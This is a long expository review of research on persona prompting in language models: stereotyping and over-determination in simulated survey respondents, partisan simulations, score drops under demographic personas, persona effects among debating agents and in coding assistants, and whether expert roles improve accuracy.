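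In all five models, surnames and interviews produced fewer marked words than labels and direct instructions did. Gemma wrote all its Hispanic self-descriptions in English when the prompt used a surname instead of a label. Lutz and colleagues suggest that labels are more closely tied to generalizations about groups in the training data, but they did not test this. A simpler possibility is that models sometimes fail to recognize the group, in which case they neither stereotype nor represent it. One model described a Mr. Jeanbaptiste, whose surname was supposed to signal a Black American, as a history enthusiast from Paris, although the prompt said that he lived in the United States.

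Gemma's interview results need some caution because the model often broke character in that format and answered as an AI. The researchers excluded those answers, which left fewer texts and made it harder for any word to reach statistical significance. The number of marked words can therefore fall even if the stereotyping does not. Llama 3.3 70B and the two OLMo 2 models rarely broke character, so this problem hardly affects their results.

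A prompt that improves portraits does not necessarily improve simulated opinions. The researchers also asked the personas 100 questions from American surveys and measured how far each model's answer probabilities were from the real group's answers. A perfect match scores 0 and random answers score 0.25. The best model, OLMo 2 7B, averaged 0.14 with labels and a direct instruction, and 0.12 with labels in an interview. With surnames, it stayed at 0.14 even in an interview, perhaps because a surname gives less information about the group.

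Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma did worse than random answers. Llama was good at identifying each group's most common answer, but in 88% of cases it gave a single answer a probability above 99.9%, leaving almost no probability for minority answers.

### Abstract language

Stereotypes can also show in how a text describes someone. People tend to use abstract language for behavior they expect from a group and concrete language for behavior that surprises them. Someone who expects Germans to be punctual might write that a German colleague "is punctual", but that a colleague from elsewhere "arrived at 8:55". In *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025) looked for this pattern in six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models wrote short texts about people such as a German who is always on time, one who is not always on time, and one who hates mice.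 They wrote either as a generic assistant or as one of 11 personas, such as a socialist or a baby boomer.

The personas hardly changed how abstract the texts were. On a scale from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete), Llama 3.1 70B scored 3.00 as an assistant when describing people with stereotypical traits. It averaged 2.84 with political personas and 3.00 with generational ones. The model also didn't describe its persona's own group more concretely, as research suggests people do. When describing millennials, it scored 3.02 as a millennial and between 3.03 and 3.07 as a member of another generation.

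Sommerauer and colleagues conclude that all the texts were stereotyped, whoever the supposed writer was. This goes further than their results allow, because the texts were about as abstract when the trait had nothing to do with the group. Models may write short character sketches in abstract language whatever the trait. The evidence that personas make little difference to abstraction is stronger, but personas did change the content. In a manual check of texts about stereotypical traits, the persona versions averaged only 2.7 out of 5 for similarity to the assistant's versions. The researchers also noticed recurring clichés about the resilience of marginalized groups, which a measure of abstraction cannot detect.

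### Measuring how much a group determines an opinion

Surveys allow a comparison with real people's answers, which these studies of free text lack. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested two Claude models and two Llama models on ten questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. For each question, each model predicted the answers of about 100 real respondents from their demographic profiles. American profiles included political views and party.

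The human data also provided a simple baseline for predicting an individual's opinions, a lookup table that gives the most common answer among other people with similar demographics. On the American questions, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and no model beat it. On the world survey, it was right 38.8% of the time, compared with 17.0% to 24.9% for models that had to give a single answer.

To find out whether the models exaggerated the influence of demographics, the researchers used eta-squared (η²), the share of all variation in answers that group membership explains:

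η² = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

It is 0 if the groups have the same average answer and 1 if everyone within a group gives the same answer while the groups differ. The stereotyping index is the model's value minus the human value:

Δη² = η²(model) − η²(human)

Suppose two equally large groups of people answer a yes-or-no question, and 55% of one group and 45% of the other agree. When a model plays the same people, the figures are 90% and 10%.

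| | Real people (55%, 45%) | Model (90%, 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between groups | 0.0025 | 0.16 |
| Variation within groups | 0.2475 | 0.09 |
| Total variation | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| η² | 0.01 | 0.64 |

Overall agreement is 50% for both the humans and the model, so a researcher who checked only the overall result would see a perfect match. Each human group is 0.05 away from this average, so the variation between groups is 0.05² = 0.0025. Dividing this by the total variation of 0.25 gives 0.01. The model's groups are each 0.4 away from the average, which gives 0.4² / 0.25 = 0.64. The stereotyping index is therefore 0.64 − 0.01 = 0.63.

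### Extreme cases and typical ones

The most extreme case Chen and colleagues report is confidence in banks. Among real Americans, political views explain only about 1.5% of the variation, and the share with "a great deal" of confidence ranges from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. In the simulated answers, political views explain up to about 67% of the variation. On whether men should earn the money while women look after the home, political views explain about 10% of the variation among real people and 60% to 69% in the models' answers.

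Most cases were much milder. The next table shows the median stereotyping index across all combinations of question and demographic attribute. The model had to choose one answer in the "single" columns and estimate the probability of each answer in the "distribution" columns.

| Model | US, single | US, distribution | World, single | World, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.048 | 0.059 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
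| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.081 | 0.104 | 0.107 | 0.103 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.030 | Unusable |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.051 | 0.031 | 0.136 | 0.054 |

Demographics typically explained about 3 to 14 percentage points more of the variation in the models' answers than in people's answers. The larger model in each family usually had the higher index, so choosing a more capable model did not solve the problem. However, all four models are older than the current generation.

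### Does the prompt inflate the index?

Asking for a single answer could create the effect without any stereotyping. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 55% of the first group and 45% of the second agree with a statement. If it has to predict each person's answer, its best guess is "agree" for everyone in the first group and "disagree" for everyone in the second. Eta-squared would then be 1 despite the correct estimates. A distribution prompt removes this problem because the model can give these percentages directly.

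If the single-answer format were the whole explanation, the index should fall to about zero with distribution prompts. On the world survey, it fell by more than half in Llama 3.3 70B and by about a third in Claude Haiku, so the format probably matters for some models. But Claude Sonnet's index barely changed on that survey, and on the American survey it rose from 0.081 to 0.104. Sonnet's American result is the best test because it covers 12 combinations of question and attribute under each format, while Haiku's covers eight under one format and 12 under the other. Haiku also failed to give a usable distribution in 40% of its answers on the world survey, and Llama 3.1 8B failed in 85%.

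Small samples may also inflate the index, and Chen and colleagues describe no correction for this. They calculated the human values from the full surveys, but the models' values from about 100 respondents per question. Small groups differ somewhat by chance, so even if the answers are unrelated to the groups, the expected value of η² for n people in k groups is about (k − 1)/(n − 1). For 99 people in seven political categories, that is 6/98, or about 0.06, which is similar to several of the American medians. The confidence intervals do not solve the problem, because they come from resampling the same small set of people.

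Chance differences of this size cannot explain a jump from 1.5% to 67%, so the extreme cases remain credible. The typical values are less certain, and the American ones also come from only three of the ten questions, because the other seven lack ordered answers that could be averaged. Measuring how much models typically exaggerate requires a larger sample and the same method for analyzing human and simulated answers.

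### Flattening and over-determination

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas from real participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions as these people. The researchers then used the same method to predict both the human and the model answers from the persona attributes. They tested the predictions only on people left out of the fitting, which avoids the upward bias of a small sample.

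In the table below, 1 stands for the total variation in human answers to a question, averaged over the 15 questions. The first two rows add up to the explained variation, apart from rounding.

| Source of variation | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and personal circumstances | 0.119 | 0.308 | 0.118 |
| Personal values | 0.072 | 0.310 | 0.351 |
| All persona attributes | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
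| Everything else | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

These figures help reconcile two complaints about simulated respondents, flattening and over-determination. In 2025 Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson reported that language models flatten identity groups, giving more uniform answers than real members do. Flattening and over-determination can happen at once if flattening means that differences within a group disappear. Chen and colleagues present them as opposites because they take flattening to mean that differences between groups disappear. In the two-group example, variation within groups falls from 0.2475 to 0.09 while variation between groups rises from 0.0025 to 0.16. Suchecki and Florès found the same combination in both models, with simulated people differing too much across personas and too little within the same persona.

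The results are weaker evidence of demographic stereotyping. Each persona listed 21 personal values, such as the importance of following rules, along with country, age, sex and other circumstances. GPT-5-mini's answers varied with country and circumstances about as much as human answers did. In absolute terms, all of its excess variation came from the values. Only Gemini also exaggerated the effect of country and circumstances, by a factor of about 2.6. The division of explained variation among attributes is approximate because the attributes overlap.

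Both models relied heavily on persona attributes that resembled the question. On whether children should learn obedience, the persona explained more variation in each model's answers than the total variation among real people. About two-thirds of the variation that the persona explained in GPT-5-mini's answers came from a single line about following rules. On interest in politics, the personas produced too little variation. GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" for 88.6% of them, compared with 33.2% of the real participants. Personas can therefore influence answers too strongly on average, even when differences between groups are lost on particular questions.

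The models had to choose a single answer, so they may have been giving each persona's most likely answer instead of imitating one of the many people who would fit the description. Suchecki and Florès did not try distribution prompts, which would have tested this. They asked GPT-5-mini the same questions three times for 1,000 personas, and the variation across repeated answers was only 12% of the human variation that the personas left unexplained. Running a simulation several times would therefore not restore much of the missing variety.

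Human survey answers also contain random error, which makes people look less predictable than they are. But error would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variation in human answers to explain the full gap with GPT-5-mini on a typical question.

### Hiding the most important attributes

Suchecki and Florès also tested what happens when the attributes a model relies on are missing. For each question, they identified the three attributes that best predicted GPT-5-mini's answers. For 1,000 personas, they either deleted these attributes from the prompt or replaced their values with "Not Recorded". For life satisfaction, for instance, they hid how the person felt about their income, their health and their main activity.

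Deleting three facts from each description reduced the total variation in the model's answers from 0.613 to 0.428 of the human level. The most common answer to each question rose from 45.1% to 55.0% of answers on average. If the model had been imitating a random person who fits the description, total variation should not have fallen, because the 1,000 people would be as varied as before and the remaining facts would only predict their answers less well.

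When three of the persona's 31 attributes were removed, the variation that the persona explained fell from 0.427 to 0.230. Marking their values as not recorded gave a similar result, 0.219, so the shorter prompt was not the main cause. The 28 remaining attributes gained influence, as the variation they could explain rose from 0.184 with the full persona to 0.230 without the other three. In an earlier version of the experiment, which hid only the most important attribute, the second most important took its place for 13 of the 15 questions.

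Results for individual questions varied widely around the averages. After the deletion, the persona explained only about a tenth as much variation in answers about life satisfaction as before, but about a quarter more in answers about whether to admit immigrants of a different ethnic group. On the immigration question, the strongest remaining attribute was openness to new experiences. Leaving a sensitive attribute out of a persona may therefore just make the model rely more on another attribute. The researchers ran this test only on GPT-5-mini, and it shows which parts of a prompt affect the answers but not how the model uses them.

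### Simulated partisans

Exaggerated personas could do more damage when they interact, since simulated people can react to one another's exaggerations. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, built personas from Americans in a large election survey in 2020. Participants had rated parties, politicians and organizations from 0 to 100. A rating of 90 or more became "You love…" in the persona, and a rating of 10 or less became "You hate…". The persona also stated the person's party, vote, ideology, main political concerns, demographics and hobbies.

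Before the personas interacted, the researchers asked each one to rate both parties. The gap between the ratings was about 15 points larger than among the survey participants. Removing the "love" and "hate" statements brought the gap into line with the survey. But with or without those statements, nearly all the Democratic personas described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and Republican personas described Democrats the same way. These judgments softened only when the researchers also removed the persona's party.

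Five hundred of the personas then shared news, reposted messages and chose whom to follow on a simulated social network resembling Twitter. With the full personas, almost nobody followed a member of the other party. As the researchers removed the "love" and "hate" statements, the party and the vote, the share of cross-party ties rose towards the 21.5% that an earlier study had found among American legislators on Twitter. Removing the same statements only from the public profiles that other users saw made little difference, so the division came mainly from each persona's own instructions. The main results are for GPT-4o mini, but three other models gave similar ones.

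As expected, personas became less partisan when the prompt no longer mentioned a party, but no version was realistic in every respect. With all three kinds of statement removed, 46.0% of Democratic personas and 22.4% of Republican ones said they would follow someone from the other party, compared with 33% and 20% in real Twitter data. In that same version, the gap in party ratings was smaller than in the survey. A researcher who adjusts personas until one result looks right may therefore make another one wrong. The Twitter figures are also only rough guides, because they describe legislators and people who followed politicians in 2012.

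Michailidis and colleagues suggest that converting a survey into a persona may cause some of the exaggeration. A survey asks people for their position on every issue, including ones they rarely think about, and the persona turns each answer into an instruction that is always present. They tried to dilute the politics by adding "You love soccer" or "You hate soccer", but the network remained just as politically divided.

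### When personas barely change the answers

Other studies find that demographic personas have little effect. Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, had three models classify social media posts as normal, offensive or hate speech while playing 21 personas, each defined by one attribute. They measured agreement between personas of the same kind, such as the different religions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. GPT-OSS-120B scored between 0.81 and 0.86 for every kind of attribute. Mistral Medium scored at least 0.83 for all but political views, where it scored 0.57. Qwen3 32B was much less consistent, with scores from 0.52 to 0.66.

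The personas mattered even less for commonsense questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Across 12 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, agreement on the answers ranged from 0.84 to 0.98. Giving a model a persona with the same age group and ethnicity as a set of human annotators generally did not bring its answers closer to theirs.

These findings are compatible with over-determination in opinion surveys. Demographic personas can lower test scores, but someone's age or ethnicity should rarely change whether a film review is positive. Human data may support this. According to Suchecki and Florès's summary of a 2024 study by Hu and Collier, demographic and similar variables account for only a modest share of the variation in people's subjective judgments about text. In such tasks, it may therefore be appropriate for a persona to barely change a model's answers.

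Similar labels can also hide stereotyped reasoning. In one example from Yang and colleagues, GPT-OSS judged a post that mocked white South Africans for looking "corporate" in swimming costumes. It labeled the post offensive both as a left-wing person and as someone without formal education, but in the second role its reasoning caricatured the persona with the line "I ain't never been to school much". It labeled the same post normal as a right-wing person and hate speech as someone with higher education.

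In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2 13B and Qwen3 4B profiles of real Americans from the World Values Survey, with up to eight attributes each. They compared more than 70,000 answers with the models' answers without a persona. Overall, the personas did not clearly bring the answers closer to those of the real respondents, and in many cases they made the match significantly worse. Answers to most of the 31 questions barely changed, while answers to a few changed a great deal. One of these models is old and the other is small, so newer ones may respond differently. But the uneven pattern resembles the contrast between the bank question and the much smaller medians in *When Synthetic Users Fail*. The distortions also disproportionately affected groups with few members in the survey,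 whose errors have little effect on an overall average.

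## Task performance under demographic personas

*Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) found that demographic personas lowered models' test scores, on some tests by more than half. A persona's politics should affect the opinions a model gives, but a persona's religion or disability should not lower the model's score on a physics or law exam.

### Nineteen personas and 24 tests

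Gupta and colleagues used 19 personas that varied by race, gender, religion, disability or politics, such as "a Religious person" and "a Donald Trump Supporter". They mainly tested the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Twenty-two of the 24 tests were subjects from MMLU, and the other two covered sports and Python programming. The model had to write out its reasoning before choosing an answer, except in programming.

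The researchers assigned each persona in the system prompt, using three instructions, and averaged each score over nine runs, three per instruction. They assigned the persona "Human" in the same way, and it scored about the same as the model with no persona. This makes "Human" a useful baseline, because its prompt includes the instruction to stay in role but names no group.

The physically disabled and religious personas scored over 35% below "Human" in relative terms. If "Human" got 60% of the questions right, for example, a persona with a 35% drop would get 39%. The man, woman and Caucasian personas showed no significant drop overall. Nearly every persona did significantly worse on at least one test, but this is weak evidence because each of the 24 tests had some chance of a false positive. The disabled persona's result is much more convincing because it differed significantly from the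 able-bodied persona's on 23 of the 24 tests.

The table shows the test with the largest relative drop for five pairs of personas.

| Higher-scoring persona | Lower-scoring persona | Test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able-bodied | Physically disabled | High school world history | 62.5% |
| Atheist | Religious | College physics | 56.4% |
| Obama supporter | Trump supporter | Programming | 48.6% |
| Jewish | Christian | College mathematics | 26.4% |
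| Lifelong Democrat | Lifelong Republican | Professional law | 16.7% |

Some of these gaps fit familiar stereotypes, such as the religious persona's weakness in physics. But the disabled persona did worse in every field, including history, where there is no obvious stereotype about disabled people. A general association between disability and inability would explain this better than specific ideas about what disabled people know.

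The effects of combined personas were not additive. The persona of a physically disabled religious person scored higher than that of either a physically disabled person or a religious person. Gupta and colleagues suggest that when only one part of the persona triggers biased reasoning about a question, the other part counteracts it.

They also asked the model directly whether a disabled or an able-bodied person is better at mathematics. It replied that disability has nothing to do with mathematical ability, although the same model had declined to do mathematics when playing a disabled person. The researchers conclude that training against bias had only a surface-level effect. But the two replies may not reflect a single underlying belief. If a persona changes which speaker the model imitates, the model can reject a stereotype when answering as the assistant and still follow it when playing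 a disabled person. In either case, a model's answers to direct questions about a group don't reliably predict how it will perform when playing a member of that group.

### Refusals and silent errors

One of the two ways the personas lowered scores was abstention, which is easy to spot. Given a law question, the disabled persona replied that it could not "physically perform tasks such as conducting legal research". Abstentions made up 58% of this persona's errors, 49% of the religious persona's and 35% of the atheist persona's. Some abstentions had little to do with ability. The atheist persona declined a question about the absolute poverty line because no higher power had set one, which looks like a reaction to the word "absolute".

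For personas defined by race, gender or politics, abstentions made up less than 11% of the errors. Most of the errors were ordinary wrong answers that showed no sign of the persona's influence. To find out whether the persona contributed to them, Gupta and colleagues compared pairs of personas only on questions that the model had answered in both roles. In college mathematics, accuracy was 39% lower for the Trump supporter persona than for the Obama supporter persona.

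The 39% figure is shaky because it comes from a single run with one instruction on a test of 99 questions. In the nine-run averages, college mathematics is not among the five largest drops the paper lists for this pair, the smallest of which is 16.9%. The moral scenarios test is better evidence of silent errors, because it has 250 questions and the Trump supporter persona scored 27% lower across the nine runs. Political personas rarely abstained, so refusals probably don't explain most of that gap.

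A developer can find abstentions by searching the output for phrases such as "as a religious person, I cannot". To find silent errors, the developer has to ask questions with known answers and compare the results with a run without the persona.

### What the instructions asked for

The experiment's instructions may have encouraged the behavior it found. One of the three was "Your responses should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona." A model could follow this by imitating the poor performance it associates with such a person. The other two told the model to answer in "strict accordance with the nature of this identity" and to stay true to the role's "characteristics and attributes".

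Gupta and colleagues argue that none of their personas has a justifiable reason to score lower on any of the tests. This is a fair standard for the model's behavior, but it doesn't show that the model would stereotype without being told to mirror anyone's abilities. Their baselines answer this objection better. The "Human" and able-bodied personas came with the same instructions as the disabled persona and scored far higher. The instructions may have made the model more likely to underperform in some roles, but the model wasn't told which roles those should be.

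The drops do not depend on the words "knowledge and abilities", although the paper has no full breakdown by instruction. With the "characteristics and attributes" instruction alone, the disabled persona scored 26% to 71% below the able-bodied one on four tests, and adding a request to avoid stereotypes did little to help. The researchers also report that the worst instruction, which they do not name, gave the disabled persona an average drop of 53%, compared with 40% across all three instructions. The other two must therefore have averaged about (3 × 40 − 53) / 2 = 33.5%, which is still a large drop.

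All three instructions are still more forceful than a plain "You are a religious person." Gupta and colleagues included that plain form among their ten candidates but did not use it in the experiment. Luz de Araujo and Roth used it with 162 personas. The best and worst personas were an average of 20.8 percentage points apart across three tests for a later version of GPT-3.5, and 4.6 points apart for GPT-4. Personas can therefore affect scores without a forceful instruction, although the gap between the best and worst of 162 personas is bound to look large.

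The persona rankings differed between the two studies. The atheist was the best persona for GPT-3.5 in Luz de Araujo and Roth's study, but in *Bias Runs Deep* it did significantly worse than "Human" on at least 20 of the 24 tests. The studies used different model versions, tests and wording, any of which could explain the difference. Small changes in wording can matter. In Luz de Araujo and Roth's experiments, Gemma 7B refused 28.7% of requests as a "black person" but only 3.0% as an "african-american person". The two labels are not exact synonyms, but a stereotype about the group should affect both similarly.

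### Newer models and noisy scores

Gupta and colleagues also tested 12 of their personas on three other models, using one instruction and a single run. In the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, all 12 scored significantly below "Human", so the update made the problem worse. In Llama 2 70B, ten of the 12 did. GPT-4-Turbo was the least affected, with significant differences for five personas. These five included both the atheist and the religious person, and both the Obama and the Trump supporter, so the differences are hard to interpret as a ranking of groups by supposed ability. On individual tests, the gaps between GPT-4-Turbo's personas reached about 20%, far less than in GPT-3.5.

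All of these models are long out of date, and nobody appears to have published a full rerun of the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. Newer studies overlap with it only partly. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) examines unjustified refusals with 15 similar personas, including a physically disabled one, but its tasks are judging politeness, offensiveness and whether one sentence follows from another. Yang and colleagues found that demographic personas rarely changed newer models' answers to commonsense questions, which require much less knowledge than college physics.

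*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov et al., 2025) found that differences between personas' benchmark scores were mostly noise. Four models answered 100 questions in each of 18 MMLU subjects. The personas were male or female, belonged to one of four ethnic groups, or were an expatriate, a migrant or a refugee. Of the 720 statistical tests comparing personas within these categories, only five showed a significant difference, and only two remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

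Five significant results is very few, since a 5% threshold would allow about 36 false positives in 720 tests even if no persona had any effect. This is probably because the statistical test counts only questions that one persona got right and the other got wrong, and there were few of these. If one persona is right on all the questions where the two differ, the exact version of the test gives a significant result only when there are at least six such questions (2 × 0.5⁶ = 3.1%, while five give 6.3%). With 100 questions per subject, the test could not have detected a gap of less than 6 percentage points, so a small but consistent disadvantage could have gone unnoticed.

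The table averages the published scores over the eight high school subjects (800 questions in total), which makes such a disadvantage easier to see.

| Model | No persona | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.6% | 71.1% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 Plus | 85.3% | 85.5% | 85.0% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 73.9% | 72.5% | 73.9% |

The gaps are at most 1.4 points and go in both directions, so the conclusion about noise is well supported for gender. It is also consistent with *Bias Runs Deep*, where the man and woman personas showed no significant drop. Sorokovikova and colleagues did not test disability, religion or politics, which had produced the largest gaps. They also assigned personas with a bare "You are a…" and allowed the model to reply only with the letter of its answer, so it could not explain, for example, that its persona's faith prevents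 it from doing chemistry.

Two further experiments by the same team found unequal treatment despite the equal test scores. In these, the identity belonged to the user. When a user asked whether an answer was correct, models accepted a woman's answer more often than a man's wherever the difference was significant, even when the answer was wrong. When users asked what salary to request in a job interview, 111 of 400 comparisons between identities showed significant differences. Women often received lower figures than men, and refugees lower figures than expatriates. In the most extreme comparison, models advised a male Asian expatriate to ask for significantly more than a female Hispanic refugee in 35 of 40 cases.

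*From Single to Societal* (Li, Liu and Feng, 2025) comes closest to repeating the original experiment because it uses the same "knowledge and abilities" instruction. It tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with five gender and four racial personas. The best and worst personas in each category were only 2.2 to 5.7 percentage points apart. In one anomaly, DeepSeek's gender personas differed from the model without a persona by an average of 18 points, though they differed from each other by at most 4.4. The instruction that seemed most likely to invite stereotyping therefore produced only modest gaps between personas in these models. No one has yet tested whether a disabled or religious persona would still do badly in a current model.

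### Whose answer prevails among cooperating agents

Li and colleagues were mainly interested in how models with personas work together. Developers sometimes have several copies of a model, called agents, discuss a problem and agree on an answer. A persona that leaves each agent's own accuracy unchanged could still affect which agents the others believe.

In the basic experiment, two agents disagreed about a GPQA question or a debatable claim, and only one of them had a persona. The researchers wrote the opening answers in advance with the same models, so the arguments stayed the same when the persona changed. After one exchange, they checked whether either agent had switched sides, and calculated two scores for each persona:

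trustworthiness = share of cases in which the other agent adopts the persona's position

insistence = 1 − share of cases in which the persona adopts the other agent's position

The difference between the most and least trusted persona averaged 6.7 percentage points across models and tasks, and the difference for insistence averaged 4.7 points. The next table shows some of the trustworthiness scores from the debates.

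| Model | No persona | Man | Woman | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.9% | 71.6% | 77.0% | 66.4% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.3% | 40.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.4% | 76.7% | 80.4% | 72.5% | 82.1% |

Li and colleagues describe this as distrust of advantaged groups. But men were slightly more persuasive than the agent with no persona, and White agents were only 1.5 to 3.7 points less persuasive than it, while Black agents were 6.7 to 9.6 points more persuasive. Extra deference to Black agents and women therefore accounts for more of the gap than distrust of White agents and men. This would fit the idea behind Marked Personas that a model treats "man" and "White" as close to the default and reacts more strongly to other labels.

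The evidence on who gives way is less consistent. According to the abstract, men and White agents insist less on their own positions, but this applies mainly to the science questions. In the debates, Gemini's male agents were more insistent than its female ones (63.0% against 60.4%), and its White agents were slightly more insistent than its Black ones. Agents' tendency to side with others like themselves was clearer. When both of Gemini's agents had the same racial persona, one persuaded the other in 46.0% of debates, compared with 33.7% across all racial pairings.

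These preferences can decide whether a group gets the right answer. In longer discussions of GPQA questions, half the agents started with the correct answer and half with the same wrong one. The researchers then swapped the racial labels but kept the opening answers. The table shows how often the group was right after five rounds, counting only discussions that ended in agreement.

| Model | 2 agents, White one right at first | 2 agents, Black one right at first | 6 agents, White ones right at first | 6 agents, Black ones right at first |
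|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.7% | 66.7% | 58.6% | 67.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.5% | 67.3% | 71.3% | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.1% | 76.1% | 67.5% | 73.7% |

With GPT-4o and DeepSeek, groups did better when the Black agents started with the correct answer. Gemini's result for groups of two agents reversed in groups of four and six. This contradicts the paper's claim that the bias persists in larger groups, at least for this model and task. But swapping demographic labels that were irrelevant to the science still changed the group's accuracy by 6 to 17 percentage points, even where the direction reversed.

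### When the identity belongs to the programmer

A coding assistant with a memory may store its user's nationality, gender and experience. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, tested whether such a profile affects the code the assistant writes. (This is a different team from the one behind *Bias Runs Deep*.) The prompt gave the identity to the user, telling the model that it was assisting a developer with a certain background. The 18 profiles combined three nationalities (Brazilian, Indian and Spanish), three genders and two levels of experience (one year or seven). Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B each attempted 1,055 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, once with each profile and once with a neutral prompt.

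Gemini solved 67.6% of the problems with the neutral prompt and fewer with each of the 18 profiles. The paper gives the average loss as 1.54 percentage points, but the figures in its table average 1.67. Only one profile, an Indian non-binary junior developer, had a significant effect after correction. With this profile, Gemini failed 78 problems that it had solved with the neutral prompt and solved 40 that it had failed, a net loss of 3.6 points. The lower scores across all profiles are weaker evidence than they seem because every profile is compared with the same single run, a limitation that also applies to Zhang and colleagues' five personas.

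GPT-OSS showed the opposite pattern. It solved 36.7% of the problems with the neutral prompt and 3.4 to 5.7 points more with each profile, and all 18 differences were significant. But the model often ran out of space before finishing an answer, which left 275 problems unanswered with the neutral prompt and 177 to 228 with the profiles. The percentages appear to be shares of all 1,055 problems, which would mean that missing answers counted as failures. Among the answers it completed, GPT-OSS was right about 50% of the time with the neutral prompt and 51% with the profiles. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because most of the missing answers were to hard problems. Still, the profiles may have done more to help the model finish its answers than to improve its programming.

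The profiles had a much clearer effect on how Gemini wrote. About 65% of its responses contained a culturally specific greeting such as "Olá" or "Namaste", and about a third contained text in the user's presumed native language, although every prompt was in English. GPT-OSS almost never used a greeting. It mentioned the user's nationality in 70% of its reasoning texts but in only 17% of its final responses, so checking only the responses would miss most of these references. The researchers tried five ways of presenting the profile and chose the one that produced the most references, so ordinary use may produce fewer.

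Every profile also significantly lowered the score of Gemini's code on a maintainability index, which uses a program's length and complexity to estimate how easy it is to modify. The average was 75.6 with the neutral prompt. The largest drop was 9.7 points, for a Spanish woman with one year of experience, while senior developers' scores fell by only 2 to 4 points. Two of the effects in Gemini were large by the researchers' own thresholds. GPT-OSS's code showed no significant change, and the abstract's description of the effects on maintainability as negligible fits only that model.

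A lower index does not necessarily mean worse help. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have written longer, more explanatory code for junior developers. A beginner might well prefer such code. The researchers also acknowledge that comments in another language could affect the index by adding lines. But experience cannot fully explain the differences in scores, because junior developers from Spain and Brazil generally received lower-scoring code than those from India.

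## Expert and novice roles and factual accuracy

Someone who wants a reliable answer about taxes may start the prompt with "You are an expert tax adviser." AI companies have encouraged this habit. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) gives three examples: Google advises developers to "assign a role", an Anthropic template begins "You are an expert AI tax analyst", and OpenAI suggests "You are a world-class Python developer."

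Anthropic's older guide *Give Claude a role* recommended describing the role in detail so that Claude could embody it better. A later Chinese edition, *透過系統提示為 Claude 賦予角色*, said that a suitable role could turn Claude into a virtual expert in the user's field. Anthropic has since dropped such claims, but it still tells developers that "even a single sentence makes a difference".

The advice to assign an expert role has a statistical rationale. In a model's training text, answers that follow a claim of expertise should be right more often than average. If the model is a mixture of the speakers in that text, an expert role should give more weight to those who know the answer. But people who claim online to be world-class experts are not always right, and companies already train their assistants to answer correctly, so the default assistant may be as accurate as any speaker the model can imitate.

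### Early results and the choice of comparison

Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, produced the best-known early evidence in favor of expert roles. They gave MMLU questions to Vicuna-13B, an open model, and asked it to answer as if it were a particular kind of expert. On average, the model scored highest as an expert in the tested subject, lower as an expert in a neighboring subject, and lowest as an expert in an unrelated one. This pattern held in all four of MMLU's subject groups, but not in every subject. In high school macroeconomics, for example, the model did little better than guessing even in the matching expert role.

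The experiment had no run without a persona, so it cannot show whether the expert role helped. Its neutral reference was the average score over four roles: "student", "average student", "person" and "average person". A model that plays an average student realistically should get some questions wrong, which would lower that reference score.

Zheng and colleagues compared 162 roles with a no-role control across nine open models. Most roles made no significant difference, some lowered accuracy, and none significantly improved it. Matching the role to the subject, such as a lawyer for law questions, raised accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points compared with a mismatched role. Model size does not explain why some models were more sensitive to roles than others. Qwen 2.5 was insensitive to every role at both 7B and 72B, while Llama 3 70B lost accuracy under many of them.

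Accuracy rose a lot when Zheng and colleagues picked the best of the 162 roles for each question after seeing the answers. This doesn't show that roles help, because picking in hindsight would raise accuracy even if roles had no systematic effect. If a model had only a 5% chance of answering a hard question correctly in any role, and its answers were independent, at least one of 162 attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁶² = 99.98%. To benefit from roles in practice, someone would have to choose the right one in advance. Zheng and colleagues tried several ways of doing so, but most did barely better than a random choice, and with Qwen they did worse.

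Results on reasoning tests were similarly mixed. *Persona is a Double-edged Sword* (Kim, Yang and Jung, 2024) found that role prompts lowered Llama 3's performance on seven of 12 datasets.

### Hard questions, asked 25 times

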